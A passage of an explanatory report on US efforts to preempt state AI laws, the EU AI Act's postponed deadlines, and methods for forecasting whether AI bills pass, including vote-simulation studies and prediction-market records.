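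The choice of bill probably hurt the supporters. Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025), several Republican lawmakers and governors also opposed the idea. A must-pass bill gives leaders leverage over members who dislike one provision only if the leaders are willing to risk the bill for it, and in this case they weren't.

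On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) put California's potential broadband funding at $1.8 billion. The order also called for draft legislation that would let states keep their rules on child safety, data centres and their own use of AI.

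An executive order can threaten a state's funding but can't repeal its law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts how Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has made that argument against each federal move since. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

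The next serious attempt in Congress came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as calling preemption a "generational mistake".

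Accounts of the draft conflict on whether it would have displaced the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which cover the most advanced models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that it would not. But a summary from Trahan's office described those laws as "federalized", and Roll Call found nothing in the bill that distinguished this from preemption. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its preemption made it harmful overall.

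The sponsors narrowed that part within seven weeks. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and gives the biggest spenders the heaviest duties. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states would keep their general laws, their rules on deploying and using AI, and their protections for minors. Nat Purser, who had concerns about the June draft, praised the "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

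Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Congress needed one "that can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to committee the same day and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Separate Senate talks on an AI safety bill had stalled by the end of that month, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

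Trahan went further after the midterm elections. A summary dated 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stronger state laws remain in force. The table shows how much the proposals have shrunk.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May 2025 | Enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | Passed the House |
| Cruz–Blackburn version, June 2025 | The same for five years, with more exemptions, if they wanted certain broadband money | Collapsed within a day; the Senate then removed the moratorium |
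| Defence bill, late 2025 | Unknown, as leaders published no text | Leaders dropped it |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Sponsors rewrote it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers in three areas of frontier safety | In committee; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Expected in the next Congress |

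The broad moratorium has little chance in 2027 and 2028, because Democrats will control what reaches the floor of both chambers. A federal minimum has a better chance in the House than anywhere else. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Juan Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses that any AI bill must survive a veto by a president who wants light regulation. He sees this as an opening for a modest law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) also thinks a federal standard is possible, but does not expect the election to end the patchwork of state rules.

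### A stable majority or a run of near misses

Supporters of the moratorium lost twice in 2025, but only the first defeat was close. The five-year version might have passed the Senate in June with one more vote. In December, the defence bill needed votes from at least seven Democratic senators, but most Democrats opposed preemption and some Republicans disliked it too, so better attendance would not have helped.

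Two failed attempts at preemption are, by themselves, weak evidence that a solid majority opposes it. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of success if preemption keeps narrowly missing, and a 5% chance if a solid majority opposes it. Two failures in a row then have a probability of 0.6² = 0.36 under the first explanation and 0.95² ≈ 0.90 under the second. An observer who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now put about 71% on the solid majority. Even that is too confident, because the attempts weren't independent. The same governors and campaigners fought both, and a senator who had joined the 99–1 vote against the moratorium would have found it awkward to support it five months later.

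The changes in the proposals are better evidence. If sponsors had believed they were one vote short, they would have offered a small concession to one more senator, as Ted Cruz did with Marsha Blackburn. Instead, by mid-2026 the leading bill had dropped most of the original idea and offered federal safety rules in exchange for the rest. This suggests that a fairly stable majority opposes overriding most state laws for little in return. It does not suggest that a majority opposes every kind of preemption, and no vote has tested a narrow version.

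After the near miss of June 2025, California enacted its frontier-safety law in September, New York followed in December, and Illinois lawmakers passed theirs in May 2026. Trahan's summary lists these three laws as the targets of the FRONTIER Act's preemption, so Congress is now bargaining over state laws that did not exist when the Senate voted. A five-year moratorium might have stopped some of them, though perhaps not California's, because the state could have turned down the broadband money.

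Passing the moratorium would also have been harder to reverse than defeating it was. Supporters brought it back within five months of losing. If it had become law in July 2025, it would have run until 2030, and the Democrats who take over Congress in January could have repealed it only with Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. One vote in 2025 could therefore have kept the moratorium in force for at least three and a half years, despite heavy election losses for the party that passed it.

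### How long close results last

The best evidence on whether close results last comes from American state referendums. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 policies put to voters since 1900 whose results fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A policy that gets 50.1% is probably much like one that gets 49.9%, so if those that narrowly pass are far more likely to be in force decades later, the likely cause is the vote itself and not the policy's popularity. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

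Just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. The gap was already more than 40 percentage points after 20 years. Many of the failed policies passed in the first years or decades after their defeat, but few did after that.

In round figures, 80 of 100 such policies would be in force a century later if they had passed, and 40 if they had failed. If passing a policy never makes it less likely to exist later, about 40 would be in force whichever way the vote went, about 20 would not be in force either way, and the other 40 would be in force only if they had passed. In the terms used for the invented AI register, those last 40 were contingent and also lasted.

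Freitas-Groff thinks results persist mainly because people lose interest. A referendum happens when a subject is unusually prominent, and afterwards few politicians want to spend time on it. The study found no sign that voters changed their minds to suit the result, or that policies built their own support. Persistence was lower for referendums that had received more news coverage or directly affected more people. After a century, it was also about a quarter lower for policies with more than 55% support, because those tend to pass eventually anyway.

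The losing side does try again after a narrow defeat. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same design to study local referendums on preserving land. Places where a referendum barely failed went on to hold about one extra referendum for every two narrow defeats.

These results apply only partly to legislatures. The design assumes that chance decides the outcome of a close vote, which is reasonable when hundreds of thousands of people vote in private. In the US House, when a bill passes by one vote, leaders often have other members who would have voted for it if needed. Comparing narrow wins with narrow defeats would therefore confuse the effect of passing a bill with the strength of the leadership.

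Legislatures can also return to a subject at any time, while changing a state constitution usually takes another referendum. Freitas-Groff's smaller samples of Congressional legislation and foreign referendums show a similar pattern, but bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, as may be happening with preemption. AI is also receiving an extraordinary amount of attention, and in the referendum data attention shortened the time a policy lasted. The gap of 40 points after 20 years is therefore probably too high an estimate for a close vote on AI law.

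Research on Congress has mostly examined when existing laws change. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined why some major laws keep their original terms while Congress soon strengthens or weakens others. They trace part of the difference to the politics of the year a law passed. Congress was more likely to change laws passed under divided government (when the party opposing the president controls at least one chamber) or when the House and Senate disagreed. This may be because a compromise between opponents doesn't satisfy either side for long.

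Any federal AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 will come from a divided government, so Congress may well reopen its details early. But outright repeals follow a different pattern. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, a study of major repeals over more than 130 years, Ragusa and Birkhead found that they surge when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority, as Republicans did in 1994. The Democrats have been out of the House majority for only four years and out of the Senate majority for two, and there is no federal moratorium for them to repeal.

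### Why early choices can stick, and why the AI Act's dates did not

Some political scientists think laws persist for reasons beyond neglect. Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that an early choice can change people's interests so that reversing it becomes steadily harder. He illustrated this with an urn containing one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle at any level. Red ends up in the majority 75% of the time if the first ball drawn is red, while the colour of the hundredth ball hardly affects the result.

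A law gains support from what people do because it exists. Companies that have spent money on complying don't want to see it wasted, or to compete with rivals who never had to spend it. An agency hires staff who know the law and want to enforce it. People who benefit from the law organise to defend it. All of this takes time, and most of it starts only when the law applies.

The AI Act is a good test because its parts were due to apply at different times. The 2026 omnibus changed only some of those dates.

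| Part of the AI Act | Original date | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Already in force; one ban added |
| Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 | Already in force |
| High-risk systems used in hiring, credit, policing and similar areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

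The official argument for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and that many governments had been late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without standards, a company selling software to rank job applicants would have had to guess how much accuracy or record-keeping the law required.

Pierson's mechanisms had barely begun to take effect on the high-risk duties. Some companies had prepared early and lost part of the benefit, but those that had not started gained 16 more months to prepare. The people the duties are meant to protect, such as job applicants and borrowers, mostly don't know that a high-risk system is assessing them, so they were unlikely to organise. Digital-rights groups argued on their behalf but were defeated.

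The agencies fit Pierson's account better. The Commission's AI Office, set up in 2024, was already supervising general-purpose models, and the omnibus extended its role to some systems built on those models. National authorities, several of which hardly existed yet, could not defend their part of the law.

The omnibus postponed the duties that were not yet in force and left the others alone, as Pierson would predict. But the high-risk duties were also the most expensive and least ready part of the Act, so Parliament and the Council might have delayed them even if companies had already been complying for a year. We can't tell from one law which explanation is right.

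Colorado is a second case. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to guard against discrimination. The state postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before its main duties had applied or any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The new version relies mostly on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC complained it drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The federal lawsuit may have contributed to the replacement, but Colorado had already delayed the law before Trump's order created the task force.

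Both laws had a long gap between adoption and application. Legislators often allow one so that companies can prepare, and it makes a law easier to pass because the burdens are still far off. It also gives opponents their best chance to change the law, before anyone is used to it. A narrow majority that passes an AI law with a two-year delay may therefore have to win a second vote to preserve it before it applies.

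Path dependence can also work against the law, because one delay can lead to another. A company that saw the high-risk duties postponed seven weeks before they were due may decide not to spend much on compliance before December 2027. If enough companies wait, governments will again hear in 2027 that business isn't ready.

The Act's framework has changed much less than its dates. It still sorts AI systems by risk, and most of its original list of high-risk uses remains. The omnibus also added a ban on nudification tools. EU laws are hard to repeal because repeal goes through the same slow procedure as passage. Repealing the Act would have required a Commission proposal, a majority of MEPs and the agreement of most governments.

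The text Parliament adopted in June 2026 (linked from HowTheyVote.eu) amends the EU's Machinery Regulation, which the Commission's proposal did not do. AI built into machines will now fall mainly under that regulation instead of directly under the AI Act. A manufacturer of factory robots has good reason to see this as a bigger change than the delay.

Studies of persistence also differ on what counts as survival. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in place if some version of it was still in force, so the AI Act would count as surviving even with its main duties postponed. Maltzman and Shipan treat a law's original bargain as over once Congress changes the law. By that standard, the AI Act's original bargain lasted less than two years.

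## Forecasting whether an AI bill will pass

Most AI bills never reach a floor vote, so a forecast has to start with the chance that a bill will get one.

### A forecast in stages

For a bill that starts in the US House, the chance of becoming law is the product of four probabilities:

P(law) = P(House votes on it) × P(House passes it) × P(Senate passes it) × P(President signs it)

Each probability after the first assumes that the bill has cleared the earlier stages. A bill popular enough to pass the House usually has better prospects in the Senate too, so a forecaster who leaves out that assumption will underestimate the Senate's support.

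For a floor vote by simple majority, the forecaster needs an expected lead, *μ*, and its standard deviation, *σ*. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve, the chance of passing is Φ(*μ*/*σ*). Φ(*z*) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of the point *z* standard deviations above the centre.

A hypothetical AI bill has a 25% chance of reaching a House vote. If it does, its expected lead is 8 votes, with a standard deviation of 15 because some members are undecided and leaders may still change the text. Its chance of winning that vote is Φ(8/15), or 70.3%, so its overall chance of passing the House is 0.25 × 0.703, or 17.6%.

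Those figures ignore absence. At 97% attendance, random absence has a standard deviation of about 3.6 votes. Independent uncertainties combine as squares, so the total becomes √(15² + 3.6²), or 15.4. The chance of winning the vote falls to 69.8% and the chance of passing the House to 17.5%. (Counting a tie as a defeat makes more difference. It lowers both floor figures by about one point.)

Absence would still reverse the result of roughly one in 15 of these votes. In about 3.5% of them it would defeat a bill that full attendance would have passed, and in about 3% it would do the opposite. Because the two effects nearly cancel, absence barely changes the forecast.

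The chance of getting a vote matters far more. Raising it from 25% to 35% would add seven percentage points to the bill's chance of passing the House. At the original 25%, with a 30% chance in the Senate and a 90% chance of a signature, the bill's chance of becoming law is just under 5%.

Leaders prefer to hold votes they expect to win. *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (Yano, Smith and Wilkerson, 2012) reports that nearly 90% of committee-approved bills survive a floor vote. In Evans's whip counts, leaders won 86% of the questions they did not withdraw. A 70% forecast is therefore rather low for a bill that leaders have scheduled, and better suits one that members have forced to the floor with a discharge petition.

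In mid-September 2026, AI regulation was still stuck at the first stage. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that Congress was divided and unlikely to vote on it soon. Forecasters of an AI safety law therefore had little reason to consider attendance at that point.

### When absence should change the forecast

Absence matters more when the forecaster is already fairly sure how members will vote, when the rules set a fixed threshold, or when one side attends less than the other. The table gives the chance of passing with and without absence, ignoring ties. The figure after "±" is the standard deviation before accounting for absence.

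| Situation | Everyone attends | Usual attendance |
|---|---|---|
| House, months ahead, lead of 8 ± 15 | 70% | 70% |
| The same, but supporters attend three points less than opponents | 70% | 54% |
| House, on the day, lead of 2 ± 2 | 84% | 69% |
| European Parliament, on the day, lead of 10 ± 5 | 98% | 82% |
| European Parliament, second reading, 380 ± 20 supporters, 361 needed | 83% | 2% |

The on-the-day House figure suits an amendment the leadership doesn't care about, but it is too pessimistic for a bill the leadership wants, because leaders can keep the vote open for latecomers and may have reserve votes. Political groups in the European Parliament can't wait for a missing delegation in the same way, so forecasters there should give more weight to the fall from 98% to 82%.

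The second-reading figure is so low because absent supporters count against a fixed threshold, as they did in the message-scanning votes.

### Predicting which bills survive

*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) counted 2,513 enacted bills out of nearly 70,000 introduced in Congress between 2001 and 2015. A model that predicted failure every time would have been right about 96% of the time, but it would have missed every bill that became law.

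Most failures happen in committee. Of the 51,762 House bills that Yano and colleagues collected from 1993 to 2011, 13.2% got out of committee. Bills from the majority party got out roughly two to five times as often as bills from the minority. The Appropriations Committee recommended about half the bills it received, while Ways and Means, which handles taxes, recommended only 7%.

Yano and colleagues examined whether a statistical model could improve on such base rates by using the text of the bills. They trained it on eight Congresses and tested it on the 6,571 bills of the next one, from 2009 and 2010. Always predicting failure gave an error rate of 12.6%. Using facts about the sponsor and the committee reduced the error rate to 11.8%, and adding the words of the bill reduced it to 9.6%.

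That improvement is useful but smaller than it sounds. The best model predicted that 434 bills would survive, and 314 of them did. It missed 514 others, well over half of all the bills that survived.

Nay's model estimated the probability that each bill would become law, so its forecasts can be judged by the Brier score, a fairer test than counting right and wrong answers. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the bill was enacted, 0 if it failed), so lower is better. Nay trained the model only on earlier Congresses and tested it on 68,863 bills.

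| Information used | Brier score at introduction | Brier score with the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Past enactment rate only | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Sponsor, committee and similar facts | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Text only | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Both | 0.029 | 0.021 |

At introduction, facts about a bill's sponsor and committee predict enactment better than its text, which alone does no better than the past enactment rate. The text becomes much more useful later, partly because a bill with a new version has usually made progress. About 87% of bills never change after introduction because they go no further. Forecasts that use the latest text are more accurate, but they often reflect what leaders have already decided.

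State legislatures enact a much larger share of their bills than Congress does, so someone who applied the congressional rate to an AI bill in California or Illinois would be far too pessimistic. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) found that states enact over 30% of their bills on average. Its models used the text of more than a million bills, along with facts about sponsors and legislatures, and predicted whether a bill would get floor action 18% more accurately on average than state-specific baselines.

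Language models create a new problem for forecasting tests, because their training data may include the outcomes of past bills. *Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could predict if 10,000 past bills would pass each chamber. One version of the prompt told the model to ignore anything that happened after the bill's introduction. Another test had it complete bill summaries, which can show whether it has memorised them. Telling a model to ignore later events is a weak safeguard, so a fair test needs bills whose outcome was unknown when the model's training ended.

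### Predicting how members will vote

Predicting individual votes is easier than predicting which bills will survive, because most members follow their party. The traditional method, an ideal-point model, uses past votes to place each member on one or more scales, often running from left to right. It also gives each bill a position and predicts a member's vote from the member's position and the bill's.

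*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) compared an ideal-point model with newer methods on US House votes from the 117th and 118th Congresses, which began in 2021 and 2023. The ideal-point model predicted between 81% and 86% of votes correctly, depending on how much past data it had. The paper's own system, in which a language model simulated each member, predicted about 92% correctly.

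Each simulated member had a profile with their party, committees, district, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. The model weighed the member's beliefs and the wishes of the district and party leaders. The simulated leaders voted first, and the other members learned the result before choosing. Accuracy fell to 81% without that step. The drop could reflect how much real members follow their leaders, but the leaders' votes may also just have revealed each party's position to the model.

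Li and colleagues checked whether the model was relying on memory by replacing members' names and bill numbers with random numbers. Accuracy fell by only one point, but the model could still have recognised a well-known bill from its contents.

Simulations of the European Parliament have been less accurate. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) covers 27,770 decisions by 710 MEPs in 47 important votes from 2024. Language models predicted each decision from the MEP's name, country, party and other details, along with anonymised speeches from the debate. The best model had a weighted F1 score of 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always predicting a vote in favour. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

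For the AI Act, one of the 47 votes, the best model correctly predicted the majority position of six of the seven political groups. It predicted that Identity and Democracy would vote against the Act, but the group's members voted 41 to 1 in favour. Across all 47 votes, the model correctly predicted a group's position 86% of the time. Information about an MEP's national party improved predictions slightly more than information about their political group, which is consistent with Hix's 2002 findings.

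The model almost never predicted an abstention, and Kreutner and colleagues left out members who didn't vote. In the final vote on the AI omnibus, 174 members abstained and 64 did not vote, so a model that predicted a vote for or against from every member would have been wrong about a third of the chamber.

Both studies used language models from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that AI systems on the forecasting website Metaculus had come close to the site's crowd by May 2026 but were still well behind its professional forecasters. Stronger models have come out since. But no model has access to whip counts that leaders keep private, or can predict days ahead which members will miss a vote because of a delayed flight.

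### Why 92% accuracy is not enough for a close vote

A model that predicts 92% of votes correctly will get about 34 wrong when 430 members vote. Each error moves the predicted lead by two votes. If the errors are independent and equally likely to favour either side, the predicted lead will typically be off by about 12 votes. If 24 of the 34 favour the same side, it will be off by 28.

Errors in predicting members' votes are likely to cluster, because the members who are hard to predict on a given bill often have the same reason for hesitating. For example, some Polish and French EPP members helped send the Mercosur agreement to court. A model that expected them to follow their group would have been wrong about all of them in the same vote.

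High average accuracy can also hide poor performance on close votes. If 95 of 100 bills pass or fail by wide margins and five are nearly tied, a model can get all 95 right, guess the other five and still score about 97%. Li and colleagues do not report a separate score for close votes. For a close vote like that on the May 2025 budget bill, a forecaster would learn more from a model's record on the 20 least predictable members than on all 435.

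### Forecasts of American AI laws

Forecasting sites offer another way to estimate a bill's chances. On some, participants state probabilities and the site combines them. On prediction markets, they trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30%.

Several forecasting sites asked about the state-law moratorium in 2025. Their last forecasts look accurate, but those made after the outcome was known don't show predictive skill. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) shows a 3% chance that the Senate would pass a budget bill containing a moratorium. That forecast had not changed for a month, and the question had opened less than a month before the Senate removed the provision, so the 3% almost certainly dates from after the vote.

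Traders on Manifold, a site that mostly uses play money, also reached the right answer, though some worried about the wrong obstacle. In the comments on *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, one trader argued that the question was really whether the Senate would "effectively end the filibuster". This trader expected the moratorium to break the Byrd rule, but the parliamentarian accepted Cruz's rewritten version, and the Senate then removed it by amendment. A forecast in stages would have estimated those two risks separately.

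Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* ended at 1%. Traders were betting partly on how the market's creator would interpret the question, because the bill changed so much that the creator had to keep clarifying the rules. After Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband money, traders asked whether a financial penalty would count. The creator decided that $500 million per state would be too little, while $40 billion might amount to a ban.

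Forecasts for 2026 are available from well before the deadline. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* counts any law that specifically overrides some state AI laws, however narrow, and any law that only penalises states for passing them, but not an executive order. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* does count an executive order, so its forecast cannot be read as the chance that Congress will pass a law. Manifold has a copy of that question under the same title. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* covered only binding legislation aimed at AI systems, with a deadline at the end of 2025.

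| Question | Forecast | Date | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law regulating AI systems by the end of 2025 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 1% | At closing | No |
| Federal preemption by 3 January 2027 (Manifold) | 38% | 24 November 2025 | No law yet |
| The same question (Manifold) | 24% | 24 March 2026 | No law yet |
| AI safety law or executive order in 2026 (Manifold) | 26% | 9 May 2026 | Open until 31 December |
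| The same question (Metaculus) | 21% | 26 July 2026 | Open until 31 December |

The 38% price dates from the week when Republican leaders were trying to put preemption into the defence bill. At about the same time, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* judged that effort "unlikely to succeed" but expected preemption to remain a live issue. Both judgements were correct. The market's higher figure may still have been reasonable, because the market ran for another 13 months and also counted much weaker laws.

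Only six people had traded on the preemption question by that November and 13 by March, so one or two traders could have moved the price a long way. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that prices on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, were more accurate than every poll-based model in national, state and Senate races. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little trading, were less accurate, and markets on AI bills look more like those.

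*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, and found that political prices stayed too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents about a week before the outcome had roughly an 83% chance of paying out. If Le's estimate for contracts more than a month from the outcome applied here, a price of 24 cents would mean a chance of about 12%. That correction may not suit a play-money market with 13 traders, but it is a reason to doubt that 24% was too low.

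### Forecasts of the AI Act and its delay

Most forecasts of whether the AI Act would be delayed used words rather than numerical probabilities. Andrews wrote in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* (2025) that a delay "looks more likely" after several governments and the Commission's technology chief supported the idea. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, called the Commission's later proposal "likely to be adopted" because it changed the timing of the high-risk duties but not their substance. By 5 March 2026, Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* was reporting that a majority of lawmakers favoured a delay.

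Then the trilogue of 28 April ended without a deal. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quoted one assessment that there was "No delay (at least for now)". On 30 June, Angene (2026) explained in *The Digital AI Omnibus* that the original dates would apply unless the omnibus was formally adopted before 2 August.

By then most of that risk had gone. Parliament had approved the deal by a wide margin, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, leaving only the signature and publication, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

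The floor vote added almost no uncertainty to this forecast. In late April, it was unclear whether negotiators would agree and whether they would do so before 2 August. A forecaster could reasonably have given a 90% chance of an eventual delay and a much lower chance of one by that date. The failed meeting should have lowered the second estimate more than the first, because both institutions still wanted a delay and the deadline gave them a reason to compromise.

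"Likely" fits a probability of 60% as well as one of 95%, so nobody can score the verbal forecasts properly. The older Metaculus questions on the AI Act do have numbers, but they overstate the forecasters' skill. Schoenegger (2021) opened a question more than two years before the Act passed, and its final estimate of the passage date was 30 May 2024, nine days after the actual one. By then Parliament had already approved the Act, and only the Council's final approval remained. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (Beck, Aldred and Morrison, 2023) finished at 99% and resolved yes, but the negotiators had settled the point months before.

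### What one resolved question can show

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. One result can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose that in May 2025 one person gave the moratorium a 3% chance of passing and another gave it 20%. They therefore gave its failure probabilities of 97% and 80%, so the fact that it failed favours the first forecaster by only about 1.2 to 1.

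Twenty results would help only a little. If each event had a 3% chance, there would be a 54% probability that none of the 20 happened. With a 10% chance each, the probability would still be 12%. Testing forecasts of rare events requires a long record, and no site has one for AI laws.

The questions also have to be reasonably independent. Three sites posted questions about the moratorium in June 2025, but the same Senate vote settled them all, so they amounted to one test. A forecaster could answer ten questions about that vote correctly and still know very little about the next one.

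Even a single forecast can show whether the forecaster understood the process, if it gives a separate probability for each stage. A forecaster who wrote in early June that the rewritten moratorium would probably satisfy the parliamentarian but might lose to an amendment would deserve more credit than one who wrote only that it had a 5% chance of passing.

### Rules for the next AI bill

A provision and the bill that carries it need separate forecasts. If a forecaster in May 2025 had given the budget bill an 85% chance of becoming law, and the moratorium a 15% chance of still being in it if it did, the moratorium's overall chance would have been about 13%. The bill became law without the moratorium, so anyone who had used the 85% forecast for both would have been confidently wrong about the moratorium.

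A provision can also turn up in an unexpected bill. Nay points out that the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 906-page health law, began as a short bill on housing taxes for members of the armed services. A forecaster who follows only bills with "artificial intelligence" in the title can miss the bill that carries the provision. It helps to list every bill that might carry it, particularly budget and defence bills, and estimate separately the chance that it passes through each one.

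Forecasters should define what would count as a "yes" before assigning a number. The definition should settle whether a funding condition, a shorter moratorium or a narrow override is enough, and whether executive action counts. The State of AI Report expects that a federal law with an explicit preemption clause would make the fight over Trump's executive order moot, so a law and an executive order are very different outcomes.

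A forecaster's time is best spent on the most uncertain stage. Before leaders schedule a vote, their public statements and the bill's sponsors are more informative than a list of likely absentees. Once they have scheduled it, the undecided members matter most. A forecaster can ignore random absence unless its standard deviation is at least a third of the uncertainty about how members will vote, because below that it adds at most about 5% to the total uncertainty. Fixed thresholds and absences concentrated on one side are worth checking for from the start.

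A forecast should allow for repeat attempts but not treat them as independent. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said arguments over federal and state AI rules were unlikely to fade, because similar arguments had held up a federal privacy law for years. Republican leaders tried again within five months.

After the two failures of 2025, the observer in the earlier example was about 70% sure that a solid majority opposes preemption. If each attempt still has a 5% chance of passing in that case and a 40% chance otherwise, the next attempt has about a 15% chance. If three such attempts were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be about 40%. But they are not independent, because a firmly opposed Congress would probably reject all three, so the correct figure is about a third. An election can change these figures, so a forecaster should estimate them again for each new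 Congress.
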